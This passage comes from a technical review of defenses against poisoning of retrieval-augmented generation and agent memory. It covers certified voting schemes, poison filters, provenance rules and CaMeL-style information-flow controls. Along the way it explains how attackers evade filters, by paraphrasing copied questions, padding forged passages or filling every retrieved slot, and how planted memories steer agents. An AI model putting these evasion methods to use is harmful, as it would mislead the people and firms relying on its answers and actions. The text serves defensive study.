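With the default settings, one poisoned text leaves 35 of the 56 combinations clean, but two leave only 20, which is less than half. The guarantee therefore covers only one poisoned text among the eight retrieved. Retrieving 20 texts raises the limit to three. Tan and colleagues also ran tests with four poisoned texts among 20, and the attacks rarely succeeded. The guarantee doesn't cover those tests, because only 560 of the 1,140 combinations are clean, just short of a majority.

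PRA-RAG's guarantee is also the hardest to interpret. It limits the angle by which poison can move the central point, but not what the model will answer. In the main tests, the average limit under attack was between 48 and 134 degrees, depending on the model, dataset and attack. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually about 90 degrees apart, so the larger limits rule out very little. Tan and colleagues state that the method doesn't need poisoned and clean passages to be strictly separable, but in an appendix they assume a gap between clean combinations and those containing poison. Without that gap, a small shift could still move the system to a poisoned combination.

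The table compares the four methods.

| Method | What the proof covers | Poison covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | The answer stays correct | One passage in ten in the main tests | 1.2 to 3.7 times the usual response time |
| ReliabilityRAG | The system selects only genuine documents | Fewer than half with a perfect NLI model, or up to a fifth with high probability otherwise | 0.61 seconds instead of 0.17 for ten documents |
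| RAGPart | The search leaves out a document that has poison in some fragments | Two fragments in five, under an assumption about their effect | Ten searches per question instead of one |
| PRA-RAG | The central point moves by a limited angle | One text in eight | About 6 seconds per question for eight texts |

Xiang and colleagues measured RobustRAG's running time at under 2 seconds for short answers, while Tan and colleagues measured it at about 26 seconds. These times aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different software and hardware.

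### Ten places that an attacker can fill

A graph certificate holds for up to a certain number of edits anywhere in the graph. Apart from RAGPart, the retrieval methods give guarantees that hold for up to a certain number of poisoned items among the few that the model reads. Each planted passage can take only one place in the top-k, so a guarantee that covers two poisoned passages among the ten retrieved also covers two planted anywhere in a corpus of millions.

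But the attacker can plant more than two passages. A tolerance of two in ten covers only two planted passages, not 20% poison in the corpus, because the retriever brings the attacker's passages together. PoisonedRAG's five planted passages, for example, took nearly all of the top five places.

Chunking weakens the budget further. If the system cuts a long forged document into ten chunks that each repeat the false account number, one upload to the policy folder could fill all ten places, so a guarantee for two passages wouldn't cover even one document.

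Xiang and colleagues justify a small budget by arguing that an attacker is unlikely to control many of a search engine's top results. They also recommend combining RobustRAG with defenses that keep poison out of the results. Such defenses are scarce. Xu and colleagues count 56 papers that mainly propose defenses, and only four of these propose defenses that act mainly on the store.

### Splitting the corpus into shards

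PGNNCert's method of dividing a graph suggests a way to get a guarantee for the whole corpus. The derivation below is not a published result. RAGPart appears to be the closest published method, but it divides each document instead of the corpus.

Suppose a hash function assigns every document in the corpus to one of $S$ shards. For each question, the system searches each shard separately. The model either answers from that shard's top-k documents alone or abstains, and each answer counts as one vote. Adding or deleting a document changes the contents of one shard, so it can change at most one vote. PGNNCert's voting bound therefore applies, with documents in place of edges. The winning answer is safe from up to $r$ added or deleted documents, where $r$ is half its lead over the runner-up, rounded down. If the winner would lose a tie, its lead counts as one vote smaller.

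For example, if 13 of 20 shards answer 2210, two answer 9934 and five abstain, $r$ is 5. Five forged documents could change the vote to 8 to 7, and a sixth could reverse it. The number of places a forgery fills in the top-k no longer matters, because filling all of them still changes only one shard's vote.

The guarantee depends on a few details:

- The system must assign whole documents to shards before cutting them into chunks. Otherwise, one document's chunks could end up in many shards.
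- Each shard's search must depend only on that shard. Embedding searches with a fixed encoder satisfy this, but some keyword searches weight words by how rare they are in the whole corpus, so one new document could affect every shard.
- The model must always give the same answer to the same input.
- If the hash uses a document's text, editing the document can move it to another shard and so change two votes. Hashing a permanent identifier avoids this.

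The system would also have to run the model 20 times for each question instead of once.

### Facts that only a few documents state

Adding shards doesn't add evidence. If $d$ documents state a fact, at most $d$ shards can contain it, and the rest should abstain. Suppose Harrow's account number appears in a letter, an invoice and a contract. At best, the vote is 3 to 0, which gives $r = 1$, because a second forged document could make it 1 to 2. With 20 shards, the chance that at least two of the three documents share a shard is about one in seven. The vote would then be 2 to 0 or 1 to 0, and a single forged document could tie or reverse it.

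If only one document states the fact, or a graph stores the account as a single triple, $r$ is 0. To survive $r$ forgeries however ties are broken, a fact needs $2r+1$ documents in separate shards, so it would need 11 to survive PoisonedRAG's five passages.

Public questions rarely have that much support. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, the correct answer appeared word for word in 31% of the documents Google returned for Natural Questions, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA, another set of general-knowledge questions. The same shortage limits RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, whose guarantees hold only when genuine documents that answer the question outnumber forgeries. Private facts, such as a supplier's bank details, may have even fewer sources.

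To fix this, a firm needs documents from sources that an attacker can't change together. Copying the same letter into every shard isn't enough, because an attacker who alters the original also changes every copy that updates automatically.

The firm could instead refuse to answer unless at least three shards agree. Two forged documents could then never produce a false account number on their own, but one might be enough to block the correct answer. The system would also refuse any question whose answer appears in only one or two documents. Requiring agreement turns some wrong answers into refusals, which suits payments but not product recalls.

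### Questions that need several passages

All these votes assume that one passage, or one shard, is enough to answer the question. Suppose one document states that Harrow Castings is a subsidiary of Harrow Group, and another gives Harrow Group's bank account. Neither alone shows where to pay Harrow Castings, so a model that reads them separately would abstain twice. ReliabilityRAG lets the model read the selected documents together, but in Shen and colleagues' tests it first discarded any document that couldn't answer the question alone, which would remove both of these.

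RobustRAG can read passages in groups, which helps when the passages needed for an answer are in the same group. But larger groups mean fewer votes, so with ten passages in groups of three, a single forged passage corrupts one vote in four. When Xiang and colleagues increased the group size, accuracy without an attack generally improved, while certified accuracy fell.

They suggest splitting such questions into steps and using RobustRAG for each. If the system splits the question without looking at any retrieved text, and each step's answer is certified against two planted passages, then two planted passages can't change the final answer. The guarantee for the whole chain is only as strong as the guarantee for its weakest step. If the subsidiary link is certified against two planted passages but the account number against only one, the final answer is certified against one. Certified accuracy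 also falls with each step. If 38% of steps were certified and the steps were independent, about 14% of two-step questions would be certified.

### GraphRAG and agent memory

No one appears to have published a certificate for GraphRAG. It is less clear whether one exists for agent memory.

PGNNCert can't be applied directly to GraphRAG because it counts edges, while GraphRAG's attacker edits documents. A language model determines how many triples each edit changes. If one document could change 12 triples, a certificate for 11 edges wouldn't cover a single document. The number of triples an edit can change also has no obvious upper limit, because a small rewording can affect how the model connects entities from other documents, as in the UKPA attack. Wen and colleagues, who designed UKPA, conclude that developers should treat graph construction as a core part of security.

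Sharding the documents before extraction would avoid the need to count triples. The system would build a separate graph from each shard, so a forged document could corrupt only one graph, however many triples it changed. The node-centric version of PGNNCert limits a new firm's influence in a similar way. But sharding would remove most of GraphRAG's ability to connect facts from different documents, which is its purpose. With 20 shards, the document about Harrow's parent company and the one with the parent's account would be in the same shard only 5% of the time.

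Ordinary GraphRAG also removes redundancy when it merges its small graphs. Three documents that give the same account can become one triple, turning three possible votes into one. Memory systems that combine similar entries have the same effect.

Agent memory has a further problem. An agent that acts on a poisoned record may write another one, and a hash function may put it in a different shard. A certificate that allowed for one poisoned record would then no longer apply. The budget would have to count the sessions the attacker originally poisoned, and the system would have to keep everything those sessions influenced in the same shard. Keeping it together is difficult when an agent draws on many old memories each time it writes a new one.

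## Filters that look for poison, and how they are tested

The guarantees for retrieval cover only a few planted passages, so a system also needs a way to keep poison from reaching the model. Most published defenses use filters, which score each retrieved passage, or the whole set, for how suspicious it looks and block anything above a threshold. A filter's miss rate is the share of poison that gets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean items it blocks.

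Researchers have reported near-perfect results for many filters. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that these results depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the poison and counted successful attacks.

### Odd wording and copied questions

Some filters measure perplexity, on the assumption that poisoned text reads unnaturally. This works against strings of meaningless characters, but attackers usually have a language model write the false statement, which makes it fluent. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the perplexities of clean and poisoned passages overlapped considerably.

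Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, tried to improve on this with a filter called RAGuard. It splits each passage $R$ into two halves and computes the average surprise per word, $f$, for each half:

$$\mathrm{PD}(R) = f(R^{\text{pre}}) - f(R^{\text{post}}), \qquad \mathrm{PM}(R) = \max\big(f(R^{\text{pre}}),\, f(R^{\text{post}})\big)$$

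A PoisonedRAG passage joins a copied question to a false statement, so its halves may differ more than those of ordinary text. RAGuard blocks a passage if its difference PD is among the highest or lowest 2.5% for a sample of the corpus, or if its maximum PM is among the highest 2.5%. It also blocks passages that are unusually similar to the question. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, RAGuard missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG's passages and blocked 2.8% of clean ones.

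The similarity test is hard to reconcile with these figures. Cheng and colleagues say they set its cutoff using 1,000 random passages, but about 67,000 passages in a corpus of 2.7 million would exceed such a cutoff. Nearly all of the 15 passages that RAGuard retrieves for each question would be among them, so they probably used a different procedure from the one they describe.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test as one of three layers. The test compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and blocks the passage if the overlap exceeds 80%. On Natural Questions, this test alone cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 4% and took about 8 milliseconds per question. But an attacker can evade it by paraphrasing the question. On average, 4.97 out of 5 paraphrased passages still reached the top 50 search results, and the test removed almost none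 of them.

### Groups of similar passages

TrustRAG relies on a different feature of PoisonedRAG, which uses one prompt to generate several passages for the same question. The passages resemble one another, so their embeddings lie close together. TrustRAG divides the retrieved embeddings into two clusters and removes a cluster that is suspiciously tight. It also checks how many words the passages have in common, to avoid discarding genuine passages that share a cluster with poison.

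In the second stage, the language model answers the question from memory, compares that answer with the remaining passages, and decides which information to trust. The table shows the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

| Poisoned passages among five | No defense | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
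| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

A single poisoned passage has no near-copies, so clustering can't identify it and the filter relies mostly on its second stage. That stage had an advantage in these tests, because the model could answer 70% of the questions correctly without retrieving anything. On HotpotQA, where it could answer only 38% that way, a single passage still succeeded 18% of the time. The second stage can't check a forged notice about Harrow Castings' bank account in the same way, because the model has no memory of the account to compare with the notice.

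*SeCon-RAG* (2025) also assumes that poison for one question forms a tight cluster. TRIS avoids this assumption by keeping the largest cluster, wherever the poison falls, but it needs many passages. With 50 retrieved passages the attack rarely succeeded, while with five it succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues say this is because clustering is unreliable with so few passages. Five planted passages could also have filled all five places, leaving no genuine ones to keep.

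### Contradictions and internal activations

Filters can also look for claims that conflict with other passages or with what the model learned in training. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports that one such detector missed some poison at every threshold, because recognizing it required information that wasn't in the retrieved passages. The detector also raised false alarms when a search for an ordinary question returned poison meant for a different question.

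The last layer of TRIS has a language model answer the question from memory, then drops passages that strongly contradict that answer. When attackers paraphrased the question, this layer cut their success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Bin Munir and colleagues also tested the layer on ten questions about events after the model's training. It abstained on all ten, so it removed no genuine passages but gave no protection either.

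Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, ignore the text and examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. RevPRAG collects the activations for the last input token at every layer. It then trains a small neural network on sets of three examples, using the loss

$$L = \max\big(d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m,\ 0\big)$$

Here $a$ and $p$ come from the same class (for example, both are poisoned answers), and $n$ comes from the other class. Training makes the distance $d(a,p)$ smaller than $d(a,n)$ by at least the margin $m$. A new answer gets the label of the closest example in a set of 100 labeled examples.

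RevPRAG detected 97% or more of poisoned answers across five models and three datasets, with false-positive rates between 0.1% and 7%. It did about as well with one poisoned passage as with five. However, its examples were all either correct answers or successful attacks, with no ordinary mistakes, so the network may partly have learned to recognize wrong answers rather than poison. The tests also didn't include an attacker who knew about RevPRAG. RevPRAG needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial model rarely have, and it flags an answer without identifying the document responsible.

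### Ranking passages and blocking them

A common measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random poisoned item gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{poison}} > s_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{poison}} = s_{\text{clean}})$$

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a filter needs one to decide which passages to block. If every clean passage scores between 0.01 and 0.10 and every poisoned one scores between 0.20 and 0.40, the AUROC is 1, but a filter that blocks only passages scoring above 0.5 misses all the poisoned ones.

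Changing a filter's threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases another. TRACE, a detector from Chen and colleagues that measures how strongly individual tokens influence an answer, had a true-positive rate above 90% on nearly every model. It could also be tuned to keep false positives below 10%. With a more balanced setting, its true-positive rate was at least 80%. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a filter that compares the words of a passage with those of the question and answer. Lowering its similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 reduced successful attacks and improved accuracy, but lowering it further made accuracy worse.

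### Removing the copied question

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations of defenses against RAG poisoning. In eight, they could verify that the poison contained the target question word for word. Five others used poison with a different giveaway, such as repeated text or an unusual length. In one of those five, a detector that only counted words would have had an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations used neither kind of poison, and there was too little published information to classify the other six, which include those of RAGuard and RevPRAG. Twelve of the 21 included no false-positive rate at the threshold the defense would use.

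Zhou and colleagues say they removed PoisonedRAG's copied question in their TrustRAG experiments, but Kumar and Sahaym found no code that does this in the released version.

Kumar and Sahaym measured how much filters depend on this feature by deleting only the copied question from PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions. In a corpus of about 24,000 documents, searches still returned 93% of the shortened passages, compared with 99% of the originals. The table gives each filter's miss rate, with its false-positive rate in parentheses.

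| Filter | Question included | Question removed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% (0.5%) | 100% (0.5%) |
| RAGuard | 19.1% (6.5%) | 76.3% (6.1%) |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 0% (14.9%) | 7.0% (15.3%) |
| RAGDefender, which also groups similar passages | 4.5% (2.5%) | 17.2% (11.7%) |
| Test for a copied question only | 0% (2.5%) | 88.2% (2.3%) |

RAGuard's AUROC also fell, from 0.953 to 0.758, so both its ranking and its decisions became worse. When the poison included the question, a test that checked only for the question outperformed RAGuard. A high score against such poison is therefore weak evidence that a filter can recognize false information.

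TrustRAG was less affected because the five passages still resembled one another. But when Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on the top five search results, all five were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG removed all five for 84. This kept the poison from the model but left it with no evidence to answer from.

### Padding the poison

PoisonedRAG's passages are also short, which makes them stand out in a medical corpus of longer abstracts but not in Natural Questions, where genuine passages vary widely in length. TrustRAG's clustering stage caught all the medical poison generated from PoisonedRAG's template. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the poison to a normal length with shuffled words, the clustering stage missed 82.7%, probably because the filler made the passages less alike. Searches still returned 96% of the padded poison.

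Kumar and Sahaym's own detector showed most clearly that a filter can rank poisoned passages above clean ones and still fail to block them. Padding the poison raised the detector's miss rate from 0% to 98.6%, a failure that AUROC alone would have hidden because it was still 0.953. With a threshold chosen to block 5% of clean passages, the detector would have missed only 32.1% of the padded poison. It had learned to treat short documents as poison, so padding pushed the poison's scores below the old threshold, though most were still higher than those of clean passages.

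Adjusting the threshold can't help if the detector's scores no longer separate poisoned passages from genuine ones. With the question removed and the length corrected, the detector's AUROC on medical poison was 0.503, about the same as guessing. The attack also became less effective, because searches returned only 18% of these passages. Editing a genuine passage so that only the target fact changed worked better for the attacker. On Natural Questions, the detector missed 94.8% of such passages after their length was corrected, and searches still returned 86% of them.

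Shuffled words are a useful experimental control, but a real attacker would choose fluent filler. RAGuard caught all the medical poison padded with shuffled words and missed 51.9% of the poison padded with genuine prose, which made the passages less surprising. Kumar and Sahaym don't count this as evidence that RAGuard depends on length, though padding with genuine prose is still a successful way to evade it.

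The study is small, with four corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents and 40 test questions for each. It proposes that copied questions and unusual length in the poison predict which benchmarks will produce near-perfect scores. This prediction held for the four corpora as a whole, but its direction was wrong for 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defense. Most of the filters were reimplementations. RAGuard missed 19.1% of the original poison in this study but only 3.8% in Cheng and colleagues' tests, so the increase in its miss rate after the copied question is removed is more informative than either rate alone.

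Kumar and Sahaym don't offer their detector as a solution. An attacker who could query it up to 500 times per document got 97.7% of poisoned documents past it.

### When every retrieved passage is poisoned

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested defenses on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B reading the top five passages. One detector looked for an unusual gap in the retriever's scores. They set its threshold to flag about 1% of clean questions.

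On HotpotQA, one poisoned passage per question made 60 answers contain the attacker's target, and the detector caught 59 of them. With five per question, it caught none of the 96 such answers, and its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46.

The detector relies on a gap between the scores of forged and genuine passages. If one forged notice scores 1.00 and the other four passages score between 0.65 and 0.70, the gap is obvious, but if all five passages are forgeries scoring between 0.98 and 1.00, there is no gap. In the five-passage test on HotpotQA, every set of search results consisted entirely of poisoned passages.

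Another detector used the lowest of the five scores. Its AUROC against five poisoned passages was 0.000, so it almost always ranked poisoned sets as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its rule would have separated them very well, but Dahal and Xiong declined to choose the rule after seeing the attack. An operator could instead flag both unusually high and unusually low scores, but this would produce more false positives.

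TrustRAG, by contrast, worked better when there was more poison, because five similar passages are easier to cluster than one. A firm that tested either defense with only one amount of poison could badly misjudge it.

### Mentioning a false answer and endorsing it

Dahal and Xiong also compared two ways of counting successful attacks. String matching, the criterion in the original PoisonedRAG tests, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains the attacker's chosen text. By this measure, 60 attacks with one poisoned passage succeeded on HotpotQA both before and after TrustRAG was applied.

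The total did not change because TrustRAG removed the attacker's text from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. When the researchers read all 40 pairs of answers, they confirmed 16 of the 20 improvements but only six of the 20 new failures. The other 14 answers counted as new failures mentioned the false claim in order to question or reject it. If the purchasing agent warned that a notice giving account 9934 was probably forged, string matching would count the warning as a successful attack.

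The researchers then had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. TrustRAG cut endorsements from 35 to 11 out of 100. An adapted version of RobustRAG also scored 60 by string matching, but it left 34 endorsements.

The judge gave no definite verdict on ten of TrustRAG's answers. Even if all ten endorsed the false claim, the total would be 21, still well below 35. In a separate sample, the judge gave definite verdicts about endorsement on 69 answers, and human readers agreed with 64 of them.

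It is less clear whether TrustRAG remained useful. For 147 of 200 ordinary HotpotQA questions, the judge couldn't decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct, compared with 80 without a defense. Some of its apparent protection may come from vague answers. Dahal and Xiong also adapted the defenses to a common system, so the original software may perform differently.

Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence backfired, raising endorsements on HotpotQA from 35 to 61. Bi and colleagues found that a similar warning helped Claude Opus 4.8, so the effect probably depends on the model.

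### False alarms when poison is rare

Most experiments use far more poison than an ordinary document store would contain. This makes false positives look less important than they are. If a share $\pi$ of the documents is poisoned and a filter catches a share $t$ of the poison with false-positive rate $f$, the probability that a flagged document is poisoned is

$$P(\text{poison} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}$$

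Suppose a firm has 10,000 documents, ten of them poisoned, and scans them with a filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It flags nine poisoned documents and about 500 clean ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged documents are poisoned, even though the filter classifies 95% of all documents correctly.

*RAGuard* (2026), unrelated to Cheng and colleagues' filter of the same name, includes a text classifier whose results show the same effect. In a test on Natural Questions with equal numbers of clean and poisoned passages, the classifier caught only 23% of the poisoned passages, and about 85% of the passages it flagged were poisoned. Together, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 4%. At those rates, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct in the firm's store, where one document in 1,000 is poisoned.

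Filters that run during a search check a different mix of clean and poisoned passages. Retrieval gathers the poison for a targeted question into the top-k, so a large share of those passages may be poisoned. For nearly every other question, none are. If the system retrieves ten clean passages and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the filter blocks at least one passage for 40% of ordinary questions. Other passages can often supply the answer, but if only one document states Harrow's account number, the filter hides it 5% of the time.

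Real false-positive rates can be higher than 5%. Cheng and colleagues found that, when no attack was under way, TrustRAG blocked 21% of clean passages on Natural Questions, 33% on HotpotQA and 47% on MS-MARCO. They were comparing TrustRAG with their own filter, but Kumar and Sahaym also found that its released code removed 12% of clean passages during an attack. *GuardRAG* (2026), a newer filter, removed at least 95% of poison on average in two attack settings and at most 10% of clean passages.

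A high rate of false alarms can still be acceptable if missing poison is costly enough. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule from decision theory, which is to block a document when its probability of being poisoned is at least

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the cost of missing a poisoned document divided by the cost of blocking a clean one. In the 10,000-document example, blocking every flagged document is worthwhile only if a miss costs at least 55 times as much as a false alarm. That may well be true for bank details, where a false alarm leads to a telephone call and a miss could lose an entire payment. It is unlikely to be true for the canteen menu.

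### Which attackers filters still stop

Testing passages for copied questions takes little enough compute to run on every search, and it stops attackers who use PoisonedRAG's code unchanged. Attackers can evade it by paraphrasing the question. Clustering is more useful because it catches attackers who plant several similar passages, even if the passages don't copy the question. To evade it, attackers must vary their passages or plant fewer of them.

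Clustering therefore pairs well with voting defenses such as RobustRAG, which tolerate a few poisoned passages but fail against many. Bin Munir and colleagues suggest a similar combination with TRIS. But the voting defense's certificate wouldn't automatically hold for the combination. It assumes that a planted passage can't change the votes of genuine ones, and a clustering filter might discard genuine passages because of the poison around them.

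Checking passages against a model's memory helps with well-known facts, especially when there is only one poisoned passage. RevPRAG may also help a firm that runs its own model, but its tests used public questions and attackers who weren't trying to evade it.

None of these filters has been shown to stop a lone, well-written forged notice about a private fact. A forged letter saying that Harrow has moved to account 9934 doesn't need to copy a question or have near-duplicates, and the model has no memory of the right account. The letter does contradict the old one, but so would a genuine letter about a change of bank. Kumar and Sahaym didn't test whether filters can separate poison from legitimate corrections. If a forged letter and a genuine one are worded alike, a filter that examines only their text can't tell them apart.

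## Controlling what is written, what it may do, and how to remove it

Even if a firm can't tell a forged letter from a genuine one by its wording, it can make sure that no letter alone can change an account number. It can restrict who writes to each data store and what the agent may do with what it reads, and it can keep the records needed to undo a mistake.

### Who may write

The simplest control is a list of who may write to each store. For example, only the finance team could add documents to the policy folder. A supplier could still submit new bank details through the portal, but the graph would mark them as pending until an employee confirmed them, and the agent would follow only confirmed triples.

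Agent memory is harder to restrict because the agent itself writes it. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks, includes memory and context poisoning in its Top 10 for AI agents, as entry ASI06. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-leader of that entry, describes a case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer copied a project from the internet and approved the agent's suggestion to install the packages it needed. Malicious content from the project then reached the agent's memory and global settings, which affected later sessions on other projects. In response, Anthropic stopped placing user memories in the system prompt, the instructions that the model treats as most authoritative. This reduced the influence of a poisoned memory, but wouldn't by itself stop anyone from planting one.

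Screening everything the agent reads for hidden commands is a poor substitute for controlling what is written. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection defenses against the attacks in MPBench. In the table, "open" attacks use commands or heavy repetition, while "disguised" attacks look like ordinary facts, past experiences or procedures.

| Defense | Poison caught | Clean items flagged | Open attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught |
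|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

PromptArmor was easily the best defense tested, but it still missed more than half of the disguised attacks. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 61.6%. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend narrowing the rules about what an agent may save and recording where each memory came from.

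Microsoft gives similar advice in its June 2026 guidance. A system should save a memory only if it reflects what the user legitimately wants, and should record its source. Ordinary software, rather than instructions to the model, should control who can access the memory. The system should check a memory again before using it. Security teams should be able to see every change, and users should be able to edit or delete what the agent remembers.

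Microsoft's Copilot strips suspected injections before saving a memory, checks explicit requests to save something against the user's intent, and logs updates. The guidance gives no figures on how well this works. The intent check might also approve instructions the user didn't write, because the "summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found in February put a company's instruction into the user's own prompt.

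### Keeping a record's origin

Rules about sources don't work if a system drops the source when it rewrites the text. In Yingyan He's tests, a filter that allowed only listed documents failed to block wording that had passed into the knowledge graph's descriptions.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, solve this by recording every input available to the model when it wrote a memory as a "parent" of that memory, so nobody has to work out which inputs the model used. They also consider recording only the three inputs most similar to the new memory, but this can miss an input that supplied a detail.

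Parents can also determine how far to trust a record. A cautious rule gives a new record $d$ the trust level of its least trusted parent:

$$\ell(d) = \min_{p\in P(d)} \ell(p)$$

Here $P(d)$ is the set of parents of $d$ and $\ell$ is the trust level. If the purchasing agent summarizes a session in which it read the employee's request and the forged email, the summary is only as trustworthy as the email, even though the agent wrote the summary.

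Merging identical facts requires a different rule. Otherwise, an attacker could lower the trust level of the genuine account number, 2210, by sending a document that repeats it. The graph should separately list each document that supports the triple. The triple then keeps the trust level of its most trusted source, and stays in the graph if the firm deletes one of the others.

Without such rules, an untrusted claim can gain authority as it moves through the system. Lin and colleagues describe three ways this happens: a summary drops the doubts in the original, a trusted tool repeats an untrusted value, or several copies of one claim look like independent confirmation. If the agent copies account 9934 from the email into the supplier database and later reads it back, the number appears to come from the database. In one study they cite, agents sometimes recorded a claim more confidently than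 the user had stated it. A defense called TMA-NM prevents this by tying a record's authority to its authenticated origin and raising that authority only when someone explicitly endorses the record. It still depends on the software labeling origins correctly.

### When a trusted source is wrong

A correct label doesn't make a claim true. If a criminal takes over Harrow Castings' real mailbox, an email giving account 9934 does come from Harrow's address. Requiring several sources to agree won't help much if the attacker can easily create more of them by opening extra portal accounts or registering new websites.

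AM-Sentry, a defense that Torres and colleagues built for memory, shows how trust in sources can fail. In its middle setting, a language model scores each potential memory from 0 to 1 for the reliability of its origin ($o$), the reliability of its information ($r$), its usefulness ($u$) and how much its type could direct the agent ($t$). The software then calculates

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1-o)$$

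and saves the memory if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6. An instruction has $t=1$, and an untrusted email has $o=0.2$. An instruction in such an email therefore has $V=0.8$, and the software rejects it. If the same instruction comes from a colleague's hijacked mailbox, where $o=0.8$, $V$ is only 0.2.

False facts get through more easily. A plain fact has $t=0$, so $V$ is zero whoever sent it. If the model also rates the fact as essential, $U$ is at least 0.6, even with the lowest reliability score. The forged account number would pass both tests. This may help explain why the middle setting still admitted 70% to 84% of the poison when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring.

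In AM-Sentry's strictest setting, a model applies a seven-point checklist and rejects anything that seems likely to change the agent's behavior. A second model then checks for signs that the poison manipulated the first. This setting admitted an average of 15% of the poison with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the agent retrieves them, dropping those that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or contain suspicious instructions. With screening at both stages, the average share of attacks that changed the agent's behavior fell from about 60% to below 12% for the first three models, and to 20% for Llama.

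The defense reduced usefulness only slightly. On a simulated week of office work, an agent using A-Mem generally scored at most 0.04 lower on F1, used here to measure how closely an answer matches a reference. The results are encouraging, but Torres and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the defense. They also found that PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of their poisoned emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. An attacker who knew AM-Sentry's checklist would also have good reason to rely on false facts.

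Lin and colleagues cite a study in which penalizing untrusted sources more heavily restored accuracy after poisoning, but could also exclude legitimate evidence. For example, a firm that ignored all emailed bank details would miss Harrow's genuine change of bank.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

Other defenses let the agent read untrusted text but limit what the text can make it do. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes these as information-flow defenses, which track where data came from and whether it may influence a sensitive action.

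CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is a prominent example. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes this pattern as splitting the agent into a privileged model, which can use tools but never receives untrusted data, and a quarantined model, which processes untrusted data but can't use tools.

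Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain how CaMeL applies this. Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay Harrow's latest invoice:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a program that finds the invoice, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment. It does this before the agent opens the invoice.
2. The quarantined model reads the invoice and supplies the two values. It can't add or change any steps in the program.
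3. Each value carries a record, called a capability, of where it came from and who may receive it. Before the payment, the software checks these records against the payment tool's policy.

A hidden instruction in the invoice to email the supplier list to a stranger has no effect, because the program has no step for sending that email. But if an attacker puts account number 9934 in the invoice, the program uses it as the account number. This attack works without any instruction, even though the privileged model planned the right actions.

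A policy could still block the payment by requiring the account number to come from a confirmed supplier record, but someone has to write that policy and the record has to be right. If the employee only asks which account Harrow uses, there may be no sensitive action to block. The agent answers 9934, and the employee makes the payment by hand. CaMeL protects well against unauthorized actions but cannot determine whether a permitted value is true.

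Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, extends this approach to memory. When planning a later task, the model receives only a description of each stored result, such as "bank details from Monday's invoice". The software retrieves the contents, with their original trust label, while carrying out the plan. It rejects any plan in which untrusted data would control an action that requires trusted data.

In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools, SPA cut the attack success rate to zero. On a version with several linked requests, the rate was 0.2%. However, turning on the label checks cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked version. Many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside data, such as the amount due on a supplier's invoice.

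*APPA* (2026) tries to recover some of this usefulness. Under strict label rules, one untrusted document can taint everything an agent does afterward. APPA instead reads the document in a separate branch, which can return only data in a prescribed form. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. The prescribed form is good at keeping out instructions, but it doesn't keep out false data that fits the form, such as a wrong account number.

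### Approval the attacker can't supply

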